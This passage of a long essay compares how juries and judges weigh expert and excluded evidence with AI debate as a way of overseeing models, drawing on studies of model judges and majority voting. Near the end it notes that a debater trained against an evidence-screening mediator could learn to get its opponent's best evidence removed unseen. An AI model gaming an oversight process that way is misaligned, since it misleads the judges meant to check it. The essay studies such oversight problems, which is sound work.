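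where *X* means that the first expert accepts the claim and *Y* means that the second does. The fraction compares how readily the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. The table gives three examples.

| Second expert | Odds if both accept the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable and independent | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Agrees 90% of the time when the first is right, 60% when the first is wrong | 6 to 1 | 86% |
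| Always agrees with the first | 4 to 1 | 80% |

By this reasoning, ten blind followers add nothing to their leader's opinion, and two independent experts on the other side should outweigh all eleven. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that a follower's opinion is generally worthless. For example, if people chose their leader carefully, their choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable. Either way, a novice needs to know how each expert formed their opinion, but can rarely find out.

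Credentials have a similar weakness. A degree or licence shows that established experts think someone has mastered the subject, so a novice who relies on it is trusting those experts. If the whole field is mistaken, a degree shows that its holder has learned the mistake. In court, credentials may not distinguish the witnesses, because both sides look for experts with impressive credentials.

A novice can assess experts' interests without technical knowledge. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Something other than bias may explain some of that gap, if companies mostly pay to study drugs they already expect to do well. The bigger limitation in court is that both sides usually pay their experts. Haack's *Trials & tribulations*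 (2003) quotes the Supreme Court's 1858 complaint that opposing expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount".

Goldman thinks track records may be the best sign of expertise, because people without expertise can check some of them. Almost nobody can calculate whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must know something that other people don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. But a juror can't investigate a witness's past predictions, and many questions in court never get a visible answer, such as whether one man would have developed lymphoma without the weedkiller.

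In an AI debate between two copies of one model, most of these signs don't help the judge, because the debaters have the same training, the same past accuracy and the same interest in winning. Asking more copies who is right helps little if they tend to make the same mistakes. The judge faces Hand's problem with only the arguments to go on, but debate judges have often done clearly better than guessing. Hand and Brewer therefore seem too pessimistic about what a judge can learn from arguments, at least where the judge can check part of what the advocates claim.

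### Deferring to experts or learning from them

In 1993, the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller argued that courts must decide what they want experts to do. A fact-finder can defer to an expert, accepting a conclusion because the expert holds it, or the expert can educate the fact-finder, who then decides independently. Allen and Miller favoured education. A trial is supposed to rest on the fact-finder's own understanding of the evidence, and deference in effect lets the witness decide the case. Deference also doesn't help when two experts disagree, since the fact-finder must first choose which one to follow.

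Jurors may need to learn very little to decide a case sensibly, so educating them may not require making them experts in a fortnight. Hans describes a lawsuit over trade secrets, studied by the legal sociologist Richard Lempert, in which complex chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. In Lempert's view, all but one of them still favoured a sensible verdict, because a fair result didn't depend on understanding the chemistry as a scientist would.

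Allen and Miller's choice closely matches a difference that Elasky and colleagues found among AI judges. Debate helped the judges that checked a criticism, but not those that took it as testimony. The judges that benefited only had to confirm the particular fault the critic had pointed out, not become better programmers.

That suggests a narrower requirement than Hand's. A fact-finder doesn't need an expert's knowledge, but the experts have to reduce their disagreement to something the fact-finder can test. Some scientific disputes allow this. A juror can understand that a study had no comparison group, or that an expert copied a number wrongly. In other disputes, the experts agree on every study and differ over how much weight to give each one, and that judgement comes from years of experience. Educating the jury won't help much there, and the jury may have to defer to someone.

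### What jurors do with scientific evidence

Jurors seem to rely more on an expert's credentials when the testimony is complex. In 1996, the psychologists Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel showed people a videotaped mock trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made a man ill. They varied the complexity of an expert's testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Credentials made little difference when the testimony was fairly simple, but people found the better-qualified expert more persuasive when it was highly complex.

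Falling back on credentials when you can't follow the argument is roughly what Goldman recommends, so the result isn't necessarily a failure. The experiment measured persuasion and can't show whether relying on credentials made people's verdicts any better.

Real jurors do pay attention to the content of expert testimony. Hans reports a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors are allowed to question witnesses. They asked experts 257 questions, of which a third were about causation and only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. Lawyers normally go through an expert's qualifications at length, though, so jurors may have had little left to ask about them. Recordings of the juries' discussions also showed jurors trying to work out whether the experts were right.

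Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011), in *Science in the jury box*, directly tested how well jurors understand scientific evidence. They showed 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware a videotaped robbery trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs in a sweatshirt. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it, and it identifies people much less precisely than ordinary DNA. Most participants had never heard of it, according to the 2007 version of *Science in the Jury Box*, which makes it a good test of whether people can learn new science during a trial.

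The jurors understood the evidence moderately well, although some misunderstood what mitochondrial DNA was or what a match implied. Those with more education, or more courses in mathematics and science, understood it better. Those who had reservations about science, or worried that the sample was contaminated, understood it less well. They may have paid less attention because they distrusted the evidence, or become suspicious because they didn't understand it.

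The statistics were a separate difficulty. The prosecution said that the test would exclude 99.98% of people, so about one person in 5,000 would match by chance. The right approach is to combine the match with the other evidence. If that evidence alone made it 1% likely that the hairs were the defendant's, a match would raise the probability to about 98%. Concluding from the match alone that the defendant is 99.98% likely to be guilty is an error called the prosecutor's fallacy. In a city of 500,000, about 100 people would match by chance. The opposite error is to dismiss the match because of those 100 people, which ignores that the test rules out the other 499,900.

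A companion article to *Science in the Jury Box* reports that the 99.98% figure did not overwhelm jurors, and that jurors' errors favoured the defence more often than the prosecution. Other experiments have found that people give DNA matches less weight than the formula would. Some of that caution is sensible, because the 98% assumes that the laboratory makes no mistakes. If it wrongly declared a match once in every hundred tests, the probability would be only about 50%. A juror who worries about laboratory mix-ups may therefore be closer to the truth than one who does the arithmetic correctly but ignores them.

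### Does an opposing expert help?

Courts rely on opposing experts and cross-examination to expose mistakes in scientific testimony, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera that Hans describes, people read a case summary with expert testimony based on either good or poor research. They could tell the two apart to some extent. Adding an opposing expert made them more sceptical in general, even when the research was good, but no better at telling good research from poor. In an earlier experiment, cross-examination did not help students notice flaws in an expert's research either.

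By contrast, the AI judges that gained from debate became more sceptical mainly of wrong solutions. An opponent who makes the fact-finder doubt correct and incorrect claims alike does little to help a court.

An opposing expert's influence may depend on what the expert says. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett tested several defence experts against a prosecution expert who testified about a fingerprint. Two defence experts neutralised the prosecution's evidence, one by saying that the print was too poor for a definite judgement and the other by saying that it excluded the defendant. An expert who discussed the method and its substantial error rates had less effect. People apparently respond more to an objection about the specific evidence than to a general warning. But neutralising evidence only helps if the evidence was bad, and the same objection from a mistaken or dishonest expert might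 have worked just as well.

A fact-finder can be misled when no opposing expert testifies. Lempert examined 13 complex jury trials and considered 11 of the verdicts at least moderately defensible. In one trial, several people with the lung disease asbestosis sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets worse over time, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury therefore awarded damages as though every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. This conclusion was reasonable given the testimony, and a professional judge who heard only that testimony could easily have made the same mistake.

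### Do professional judges understand the science any better?

American law assumes that judges understand science well enough to protect juries from bad science. From 1923, the usual test for scientific testimony was whether its methods had gained general acceptance in their field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court instead made federal judges "gatekeepers", who must assess for themselves whether the science is sound enough for a jury to hear. They consider whether the theory can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong answers, and whether the field accepts it, but no single factor is decisive.

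These factors closely resemble Goldman's signs. Peer review and general acceptance are forms of agreement among experts, and an error rate is a method's track record. Gatekeeping therefore gives Hand's problem to the professional judge first, without solving it. Cheng objects in *The Consensus Rule* that judges usually know no more about the subject than jurors do, so it's unclear how they can be effective gatekeepers. In *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, Hans and Saks (2018) quote an appeals judge who, when the *Daubert* case came back from the Supreme Court, described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

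Surveys support him. In 2001, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published interviews with 400 state trial judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported the gatekeeping role, but only about 5% clearly understood falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be one that evidence could prove wrong, and only about 4% clearly understood error rates. Hans cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. The two results can't show that jurors know more science than judges, because recognising why an experiment needs a control group is easier than explaining falsifiability to an interviewer.

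In a study published in 2000, Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave 144 Florida judges a task closer to their actual job, deciding whether to admit expert testimony. The judges read about a psychologist's research that one side wanted to use in a harassment case. Some read about a sound experiment, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. Neither the flaws nor peer review clearly affected whether the judges would admit the testimony, although a judge can check for peer review without understanding the research.

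Evidence from real rulings is harder to interpret. In *Scientific Disciplines and the Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Courts*, O'Brien, Hawkins and Loesch studied 575 disputes over expert evidence in federal trial courts. Judges favoured natural scientists and medical experts over social scientists, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the experts, judges and cases. The researchers suggest that non-specialists use a scientist's discipline as a shortcut, much as Cooper's mock jurors used credentials. The natural scientists' evidence may also have been better on average, and adjusting for the experts' backgrounds could not fully rule this out. Beecher-Monas argues that many judges ignore the science and rely on rules of convenience, and so exclude uncontroversial research and admit claims with no scientific basis.

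Professional judges have more practice than jurors. CSAFE's *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (2021) summarises a national survey in which judges reported that 37.4% of their past cases had involved forensic evidence, and most had received some training in it since joining the bench. They rated DNA as the most reliable and bite marks and shoeprints as the least, which broadly matches the conclusions of scientific reviews about DNA and bite marks. Judges with more training were more likely to see themselves as gatekeepers. Experience can evidently teach a judge which common techniques to distrust, but it helps less with an unfamiliar chemical or a new statistical method.

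Legal training teaches people to test witnesses and apply rules, but not to tell whether a study is sound. Hans cites a survey in which only 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology. She also describes an experiment in which law students and state judges, like other people, rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views. A jury may include someone with technical training, such as a nurse or an engineer. In the Delaware experiment, 43% of the mock jurors had used mathematics or science at work, although for most of them that experience was slight. The studies of judges and jurors used different tasks, so they can't show which group is better at choosing between experts. But they give little reason to transfer a case to a professional judge merely because the science is difficult.

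### Special juries, specialist judges and neutral experts

If neither fact-finder has the knowledge, a court could choose one that does. England and the United States used special juries for many years, selecting jurors for their experience or education. These juries fell out of use as lawmakers began to prefer juries that reflect the whole community. The Delaware results suggest that educated jurors would understand more, but Hans and Saks advise against reviving special juries. One expert juror might dominate the rest, and knowledge does not remove bias. In research on climate change, more scientifically literate people assessed the evidence with more bias, perhaps because they were better at finding reasons for what they already believed.

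Specialist judges come closest to what Brewer wanted. Germany's Federal Patent Court, for example, has judges with scientific or engineering qualifications who sit alongside legally trained ones. Such judges are still laypeople outside their own fields, as a chemist would be in a software case. Laser, in *Scientific Educations Among U.S. Judges*, recommends appointing more scientifically trained judges in the United States, but warns that these judges might become too specialised and that industries might gain too much influence over them.

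On Goldman's account, experts assess other experts partly by comparing those experts' opinions with their own, which a novice can't do. This helps a specialist judge when the field has settled the question, but it could be a risk when the field is divided, because the judge may already belong to one side. The losing party can't cross-examine the judge's private knowledge.

Hand preferred neutral experts who would advise the jury on the science. American federal judges can appoint such experts but rarely do. In the 1990s, a judge overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported after about two years that the evidence did not show that implants caused immune system diseases. The scientists had no client to please, which removed that source of bias. But someone without expertise still has to choose the neutral experts, who can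 be wrong or belong to one camp in a divided field.

A jury would probably defer to a neutral expert, and often it should, for the same reason that a debate judge may do best to agree with a model that is usually right. Suppose the expert is right in 90 cases out of 100. A jury that rejected eight of the ten wrong opinions and only nine of the 90 right ones would be very good at telling them apart, but it would reach the correct answer in 89 cases, one fewer than if it had always agreed with the expert. The same scrutiny could make the jury more accurate if the expert were less reliable.

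Cheng would go further and have fact-finders follow the consensus of the relevant scientists instead of assessing the science. This replaces a question jurors can't answer with one they might be able to, but it works only where a consensus exists and the right people hold it. Dentists who compare bite marks for a living may agree that the method works. Someone then has to choose between experts again, by deciding whether to ask the dentists or the statisticians who doubt the method.

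The easier alternative is to teach the fact-finder. Judges in patent cases routinely receive tutorials on the technology before the opposing experts testify. Hans reports that an introductory video on patents greatly increased people's knowledge in a small study, although some lawyers thought it favoured patent holders. *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2006) reports that in the Delaware experiment, jurors who could take notes and had a notebook with the experts' slides, a glossary and a checklist understood more than those who could only take notes. Helm and Dunlea describe the effect of such tools as "modest". These tools help people follow what each expert said, but jurors who understand both experts may still not know which one to believe.

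## Should some evidence be kept from the fact-finder?

Tutorials and notebooks help jurors use the evidence they hear, but much of evidence law keeps relevant information from them. Dufraimont (2008), in *Evidence Law and the Jury*, calls this a puzzle, since common sense suggests that people get closest to the truth by reasoning freely from everything available. Like jurors, debate judges decide based on what others let them see.

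### What courts keep out, and why

In American federal courts, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Crushendo's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a study guide, gives the example of a fifteenth graphic autopsy photograph in a murder trial where nobody disputes the cause of death. The photograph adds almost nothing, and it may make jurors angry enough to convict whoever is on trial. Under this test, evidence still reaches the jury if its dangers only slightly outweigh its value. The law professor D. Craig Lewis argues that the test unconstitutionally puts most of the risk of error on criminal defendants.

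Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it says. If a neighbour testifies that her sister described seeing the defendant run away, nobody can ask the sister how dark it was. Courts generally exclude such statements, with many exceptions. They may admit the same words for another purpose, such as explaining why the neighbour called the police, and tell jurors to use them only for that.

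Jurors also aren't allowed to do their own research, partly because neither side can respond to something it doesn't know a juror has read. Research can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, which may have happened to the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study.

Other rules exclude evidence for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A client's confession to a lawyer may be the best evidence in the case, but people would not speak frankly to their lawyers if courts could use what they said. Courts may also exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška called rules that aim at accuracy "intrinsic" and the others "extrinsic". Some rules have both kinds of purpose, such as the rule against using an offer to settle a lawsuit as proof of fault. The offer is weak proof because the person making it may just want to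 end the dispute, and people would make fewer offers if courts could use them this way.

An experiment showing that lawyer-client privilege leads to wrong verdicts would therefore not refute the case for the privilege, but the same finding about Rule 403's ban on unfairly prejudicial evidence would weaken the case for that rule much more.

### When can less evidence lead to a better verdict?

The case for excluding evidence depends on people giving it the wrong weight. Someone who weighed every piece correctly would have no reason to avoid any of it, apart from the time it takes to consider.

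Suppose the other evidence makes the odds of guilt 3 to 1, or 75%, and an old conviction for a similar crime should double those odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. A jury that gives the old conviction too much weight might multiply the odds by ten instead, reach 97%, and convict, even though 86% is below the 91% threshold that Blackstone's ratio suggests. A jury that never heard about it would stay at 75% and rightly acquit. But if the other evidence had made the odds 9 to 1, or 90%, the old conviction should have raised the probability to 95%, and excluding it would lead the jury to acquit someone whose guilt met the threshold.

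More generally, suppose a piece of evidence should multiply the odds of guilt by *r*, and jurors would multiply them by some larger number *w*. Comparing the odds as ratios, excluding the evidence leaves jurors closer to the correct odds only if

*w* > *r*²

Evidence that should double the odds is better left out only if jurors would more than quadruple them. If it should multiply the odds by 100, jurors would have to multiply them by more than 10,000. Exclusion therefore makes most sense for weak evidence that people greatly overrate, which is roughly what Rule 403 describes.

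The philosopher Larry Laudan argues in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2006) that courts exclude far too much evidence. He thinks juries should hear everything relevant and nothing else. He separates how many mistakes a court makes from how those mistakes divide between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Nearly everyone agrees that wrongful convictions are worse, but Laudan wants the standard of proof to account for that. A court that also withholds good evidence to protect defendants will make more mistakes overall.

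Laudan's argument is strongest for reliable evidence, such as a voluntary confession that includes details only the culprit could know. It is weaker for the fifteenth photograph, which he could exclude only by calling it irrelevant. A middle course is to admit the evidence and warn the jury why it might be wrong. Dufraimont notes that Canadian courts require such a warning when the prosecution relies on an eyewitness identification that the defence disputes.

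Telling jurors to ignore something completely is less reliable. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an early experiment in which 30 mock juries heard a case about a car accident. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned that the driver was uninsured and $37,000 when they learned that he was insured. When they learned that he was insured but the judge told them to disregard it, they awarded $46,000. The instruction seems to have drawn attention to the insurance, although with so few juries the difference between $37,000 and $46,000 may be due to chance.

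Jurors' willingness to ignore evidence also depends on the reason for excluding it. In 1997, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave students a summary of a weak murder case. The table shows how many would convict, depending on what they learned about a recorded phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself.

| What the students learned about the recording | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
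| The judge allowed it | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge excluded it because nobody could make out the words | 24% |

Students ignored the recording when they had reason to think it was worthless, but many used it when the only objection was how the police had obtained it. A later meta-analysis, quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, found the same pattern across many experiments. Instructions to disregard evidence against the defendant worked less well when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was illegal. Jurors seem to resist extrinsic rules in particular, perhaps because they are trying to reach the right answer.

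### Do the rules lead to better evidence?

In *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988), Dale Nance argued that rules excluding evidence make the parties bring better evidence. Laudan's objection leaves out this effect because it treats the evidence as fixed, so that excluding some of it can only leave less. If a lawyer can't use a neighbour's account of what her sister saw, the lawyer has to find the sister, and the jury then hears more than it would have without the rule. Trial Ad Notes' *Is Evidence Law Just for Juries* (2007) gives another example. A party who can't use someone's past behaviour to show what they did on a particular day has to look harder for evidence about that day.

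This works only if better evidence exists and the party can get it. If the sister has died, excluding her statement won't produce better evidence. Nance's argument therefore supports a rule that depends on what else was available, rather than a general ban. The party must also be able to afford to look for better evidence, so a strict rule may hurt a poorly funded defendant more than the prosecution.

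Nance's explanation doesn't depend on jurors being bad at weighing evidence, because even a perfect fact-finder would want the sister in court. The rule against secret research doesn't depend on it either, since a professional judge who reads about the case at home also denies both sides the chance to reply.

### Would a court without a jury need them?

The traditional explanation is that evidence law exists to control untrained jurors. *Binding Hercules* (2023), a proposal for bench trials, points out that some federal rules mention juries. Rule 104(c), for example, requires judges to hold certain hearings where the jury can't hear them. Most of the rules also apply in bench trials, but *Epistemic Exceptionalism* (Steiner-Dillon, 2019) reports that courts often relax them there because they trust judges to reason more competently and objectively than lay people.

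Schauer (2006), in *On the Supposed Jury-Dependence of Evidence Law*, questions whether judges can be trusted to handle dangerous evidence. If the rules guard against ordinary human weaknesses, trusting judges without them requires some reason to think judges don't share those weaknesses. Judges' confidence in themselves is not much of a reason, because professionals tend to overestimate their abilities.

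Damaška thought the rules depended on features of the traditional common-law trial, including the jury, the parties' control over the evidence, and a short, continuous hearing. In *Evidence Law Adrift* (1997), he argued that the rules lose much of their purpose as those features disappear. Excluding evidence is also harder in practice without a jury, because the judge who rules on a document usually has to read it and, if it is excluded, decide the case as though they hadn't.

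Schauer may be right that judges need protection from misleading evidence, and Damaška may also be right that a judge who rules on its admissibility can't get that protection. Dufraimont concludes that no single theory explains every rule of evidence. She thinks concerns about juries justify a rule only where there is good evidence that jurors misjudge that kind of proof, since research does not show that jurors are generally incompetent.

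### Can professional judges ignore what they have seen?

Appeal courts usually presume that judges can disregard inadmissible evidence. Landsman and Rakos (1994) ran the first experiment to test this on judges, reported in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information*. Judges and jury-eligible adults read about an injury lawsuit. Some of them also learned that the defendant had made safety improvements after the accident, and that an earlier judge had ruled this evidence inadmissible. The evidence influenced the judges about as much as it influenced the lay people. However, the experiment covered only one kind of evidence, and the judges might have found their own ruling easier to follow than someone else's.

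Wistrich and colleagues therefore tested 265 sitting American judges on seven invented cases, usually letting them make the ruling themselves. For each case, they compared judges who saw the forbidden information with judges who didn't. The table's last column covers only judges who were supposed to ignore the information, mostly because they had just excluded it.

| Forbidden information | Decision | Did not see it | Saw it |
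|---|---|---|---|
| Injured man would settle for $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Injured man wanted at least $10 million | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
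| Drug offender's further crimes, revealed under a promise not to use them | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Police search found drugs and a murder weapon | Accepted that the search was justified | 24% | 28% |
| Robbery suspect confessed after police refused him a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The forbidden information changed decisions in the first five cases (six rows, because the settlement case had two versions). The effect of the fraud conviction could more easily be due to chance than the others. The settlement demands changed the median award less dramatically than the average award. The median fell from $600,000 to $500,000 with the low demand and rose from $700,000 to $1 million with the high one.

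In the case about a taped private talk with a lawyer, a film consultant named Jones said that a studio's owner had promised him over breakfast that he would get a producer credit. A waitress thought she had heard the promise, and the owner was too ill to testify. On the tape, Jones told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. A third of the judges who heard the tape admitted it as evidence. The judges who excluded it were still much less likely to find for Jones than judges who never heard it. Some wrote that they would withdraw from the case.

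The gap is very unlikely to have arisen because the judges who excluded the tape were less sympathetic to Jones from the start. For that to explain it, all 12 judges who admitted the tape would have had to find for Jones if they hadn't heard it.

However, ignoring the tape would not have made these judges more accurate. Jones had admitted that his claim was false, so a judge who secretly relied on the tape broke the law of privilege but probably reached the true answer. The suspect's confession included a detail that the police hadn't told him, yet about four in five judges followed the rule and acquitted. These cases measure how well judges obey evidence rules, which is different from how well they find facts. The settlement demands are clearer evidence of bad judgement, since an injury isn't worth much less or much more because of what a lawyer asked for.

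Wistrich and colleagues could not explain why the judges did better in the last two cases. Both cases involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubt that judges take lawyer-client privilege less seriously than a suspect's right to a lawyer. They also suggest that judges may be more careful when an appeal court is likely to check the decision. The experiments would have detected a difference of 30 percentage points about nine times out of ten but would usually have missed a difference of 10 points, so they rule out a large effect more convincingly than a small one.

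These experiments included no lay people, so they don't show that judges are as bad as jurors at ignoring evidence. Only Landsman and Rakos made that comparison. *On the Supposed Expertise of Judges in Evaluating Evidence*, a reply to Schauer, agrees that studies comparing judges and jurors are very scarce.

But a jury can have an advantage even if it is no better than a judge at ignoring evidence. In a jury trial, the professional judge can read a privileged document and keep it from the jurors, which is impossible when the judge also decides the facts. Wistrich and colleagues count this as a reason to prefer juries. A court could get much of the same benefit by having one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence and another decide the case, though both judges would then have to learn the case.

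### Questions and notes

Some restrictions limit what jurors can do with the evidence. According to Advocate's *The art of judging*, American jurors typically can't question witnesses, out of concern that a juror who starts investigating may take a side before hearing all the evidence. Courts that allow questions usually have jurors write them down so that the judge can reject improper ones. Some courts also don't let jurors take notes, for fear that they will miss testimony while they write.

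Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod chose at random which juries could take notes or ask questions, first in 67 real trials in Wisconsin and then in 160 in state and federal courts across 33 states. Jurors, judges and lawyers filled in questionnaires afterwards. Jurors asked between 2.3 and 5.1 questions per trial on average, or less than one an hour, according to The Jury Expert. Those who could ask questions felt better informed and thought the lawyers had questioned witnesses more thoroughly. In Wisconsin, note-taking made jurors more satisfied and did not distract them. Heuer and Penrod concluded that neither practice did any harm (*Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*, 1996).

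Random assignment makes these trials much better evidence than the opinions of judges who already allow questions. But nobody knew the correct verdicts, so the trials can't show whether jurors became more accurate. Feeling better informed is poor evidence of accuracy, since people grew more confident after a consultancy without judging any better. The case for notes is stronger because other research has tested memory directly. *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* (Lorek, Centifanti and colleagues, 2019) reports that taking notes helps jurors remember the evidence.

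In a debate published by Judicature (2016), opponents of questions reply that a loss of neutrality would be hard to detect. That is a fair criticism of questionnaires, but it also means the opponents have little evidence of harm. Questions may matter less than either side expects. In Khan and colleagues' AI debates, where researchers could check the answers, letting human judges question the debaters didn't change the judges' accuracy.

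### Should AI debate have rules of evidence?

Researchers hide a source text from the debate judge to create an information gap, not to protect the judge from anything in it. Judges who could read the text did best in both Khan and colleagues' and Kenton and colleagues' experiments, so these results don't support keeping evidence from jurors. But they aren't strong evidence against it, because a science-fiction story contains little that would unfairly turn a reader against one of the answers.

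There is more support for limiting what the advocates say about the evidence. Khan and colleagues' model judges were more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments. Banning the rhetorical techniques that swayed Liu and colleagues' judges might also help, although the judges did no better than guessing with or without them.

One proposal for AI debate is to borrow directly from evidence law, because courts have long experience with high-stakes disputes in which both sides want to win. Developers could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove those arguments before the debate judge sees them, much as a professional judge screens evidence for a jury.

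Removing material should work better than telling the judge to ignore it. Khan and colleagues told their model judges to trust only verified quotes, but some judges still believed unverified ones. A program could delete unverified quotes before the judge read the debate. Deleting them would also give debaters the incentive that Nance describes. A debater who has read the story can usually replace a doubtful quote with a real one, so the judge would lose little.

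A critic of the proposal doubted that evidence law is a good guide to the truth, because the rules may have developed to suit the legal system's other purposes and the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads jurors. The reply was that accuracy is the rules' stated aim and that courts interpret exceptions such as privileges narrowly. But that doesn't show that the rules achieve their aim. Dufraimont describes them as piecemeal responses to perceived problems, without an overall plan, and courts adopted most of them long before anyone ran experiments on jurors.

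Even a rule that works for jurors may not suit a model. A model judge might be unaffected by a gruesome photograph but strongly favour whichever argument it reads first, a weakness that evidence law doesn't address. Since researchers know the answers to their test questions, they could try each rule separately and keep the ones that make judges more accurate. They would also have to test the mediator after training the debaters against it, because a debater that learned to get its opponent's best evidence removed would win more often, and the judge wouldn't see what had been removed.

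## Does a jury decide better than one person?

Rules of evidence are meant to keep misleading material from the fact-finder. A jury offers a different protection, because the other eleven jurors can correct or outvote one who makes a mistake. Most AI debate experiments lack this protection because they use a single judge.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's opinion. His theorem concerns questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is more than one half, and that voters' mistakes are independent. As the group grows, the majority then becomes more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 100%.

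For three voters, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.60, this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. The table gives the same calculation for larger groups and for voters who are usually wrong.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% of the time | 42.5% | 37% | 16% |

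Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, describe the theorem as highly sensitive to voters' accuracy. If voters are even slightly less accurate than a coin toss, adding more of them makes the group less accurate.

The theorem also doesn't say that a group beats an expert. Eleven people who are each right 60% of the time do about as well as one person who is right 75% of the time. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example with five voters, three of them right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. Their majority is right 82% of the time, so they would do better to let the best voter decide. The ideal rule gives each voter a weight of

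log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

which in this example makes the best voter's weight larger than the other four combined. But a court rarely knows how accurate each juror is, and equal votes are a reasonable choice when nobody can tell who is best.

### When judges make the same mistakes

Real groups clearly break the assumption of independence. Jurors watch the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool most of them at once.

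A jury can be less accurate than one of its own members. Suppose each juror is right 90% of the time in half of the cases and 30% of the time in the other half, where the evidence is misleading, for an average of 60%. A majority of eleven such jurors will be right in nearly all of the first half but only 8% of the second, or 54% overall. The jury does worse in the second half because a majority vote is wrong more often than a single juror when most jurors are likely to be wrong.

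Influence between jurors can also undo the gain. Suppose each juror forms an independent opinion that is right with probability *p*, but then, with probability *r*, copies the foreman instead. When the foreman is wrong, each of the other jurors is right with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. For *p* = 0.60, this is below one half when *r* is more than one in six. A very large jury will then almost always vote with the foreman, so it is no more accurate than the foreman alone.

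Model judges can be much less independent than this. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, without any debate. They asked the same model several times and took a majority vote. They then measured the correlation between the votes' errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means all the votes on a question are right or wrong together. On a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

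If three judges are independent and each is right 60% of the time, their majority vote should be right 64.8% of the time. By the formula that Yang and colleagues use, this falls to 60.3% if the correlation between judges is 0.7, and to 60.0% if it is 0.95. The formula's predictions for real votes were typically off by less than one percentage point, compared with eight or nine for predictions that assumed independence.

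The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The slight gains from three and five votes amount to only five and eight more correct answers out of 419. Since the model was right less than half the time, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, but its votes were so similar that adding more made little difference.

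Juries of models from different families didn't make independent errors either, and they were less accurate than independent judges of the same ability would have been. They may still have been better than repeated votes from one model, but models from five companies don't provide five independent opinions. One reason may be that the models share a bias, which voting can't cancel. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models on checking solutions, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were wrong answers they accepted.

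Other experiments have found larger benefits. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), panels of model judges checked whether summaries were complete. Accuracy rose steadily until the panel had seven or eight judges, then declined slightly. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had three copies of one model discuss whether a piece of reasoning was sound. A jury of gpt-oss-120b copies scored 82.3 out of 100, 13 points better than the best single judge, and a jury of a smaller Qwen model gained almost 12. Juries of different models scored roughly 80 to 84, so the models' ability mattered more than their variety.

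The copies caught more of what they were looking for, and what they flagged was about as reliable as before. These gains don't contradict the findings of Yang and colleagues, because the copies talked to each other. One copy may notice a fault that the others missed and point it out, which can't happen when judges vote without talking. But discussion can also spread errors. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that discussion sharply amplified model judges' biases.

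### What discussion adds to a jury's first vote

Kalven and Zeisel thought discussion rarely changed a real jury's verdict, because the side with a majority at the start usually won. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans examined this with questionnaires from 3,497 jurors in the same four American courts where Eisenberg and colleagues compared judges and juries.

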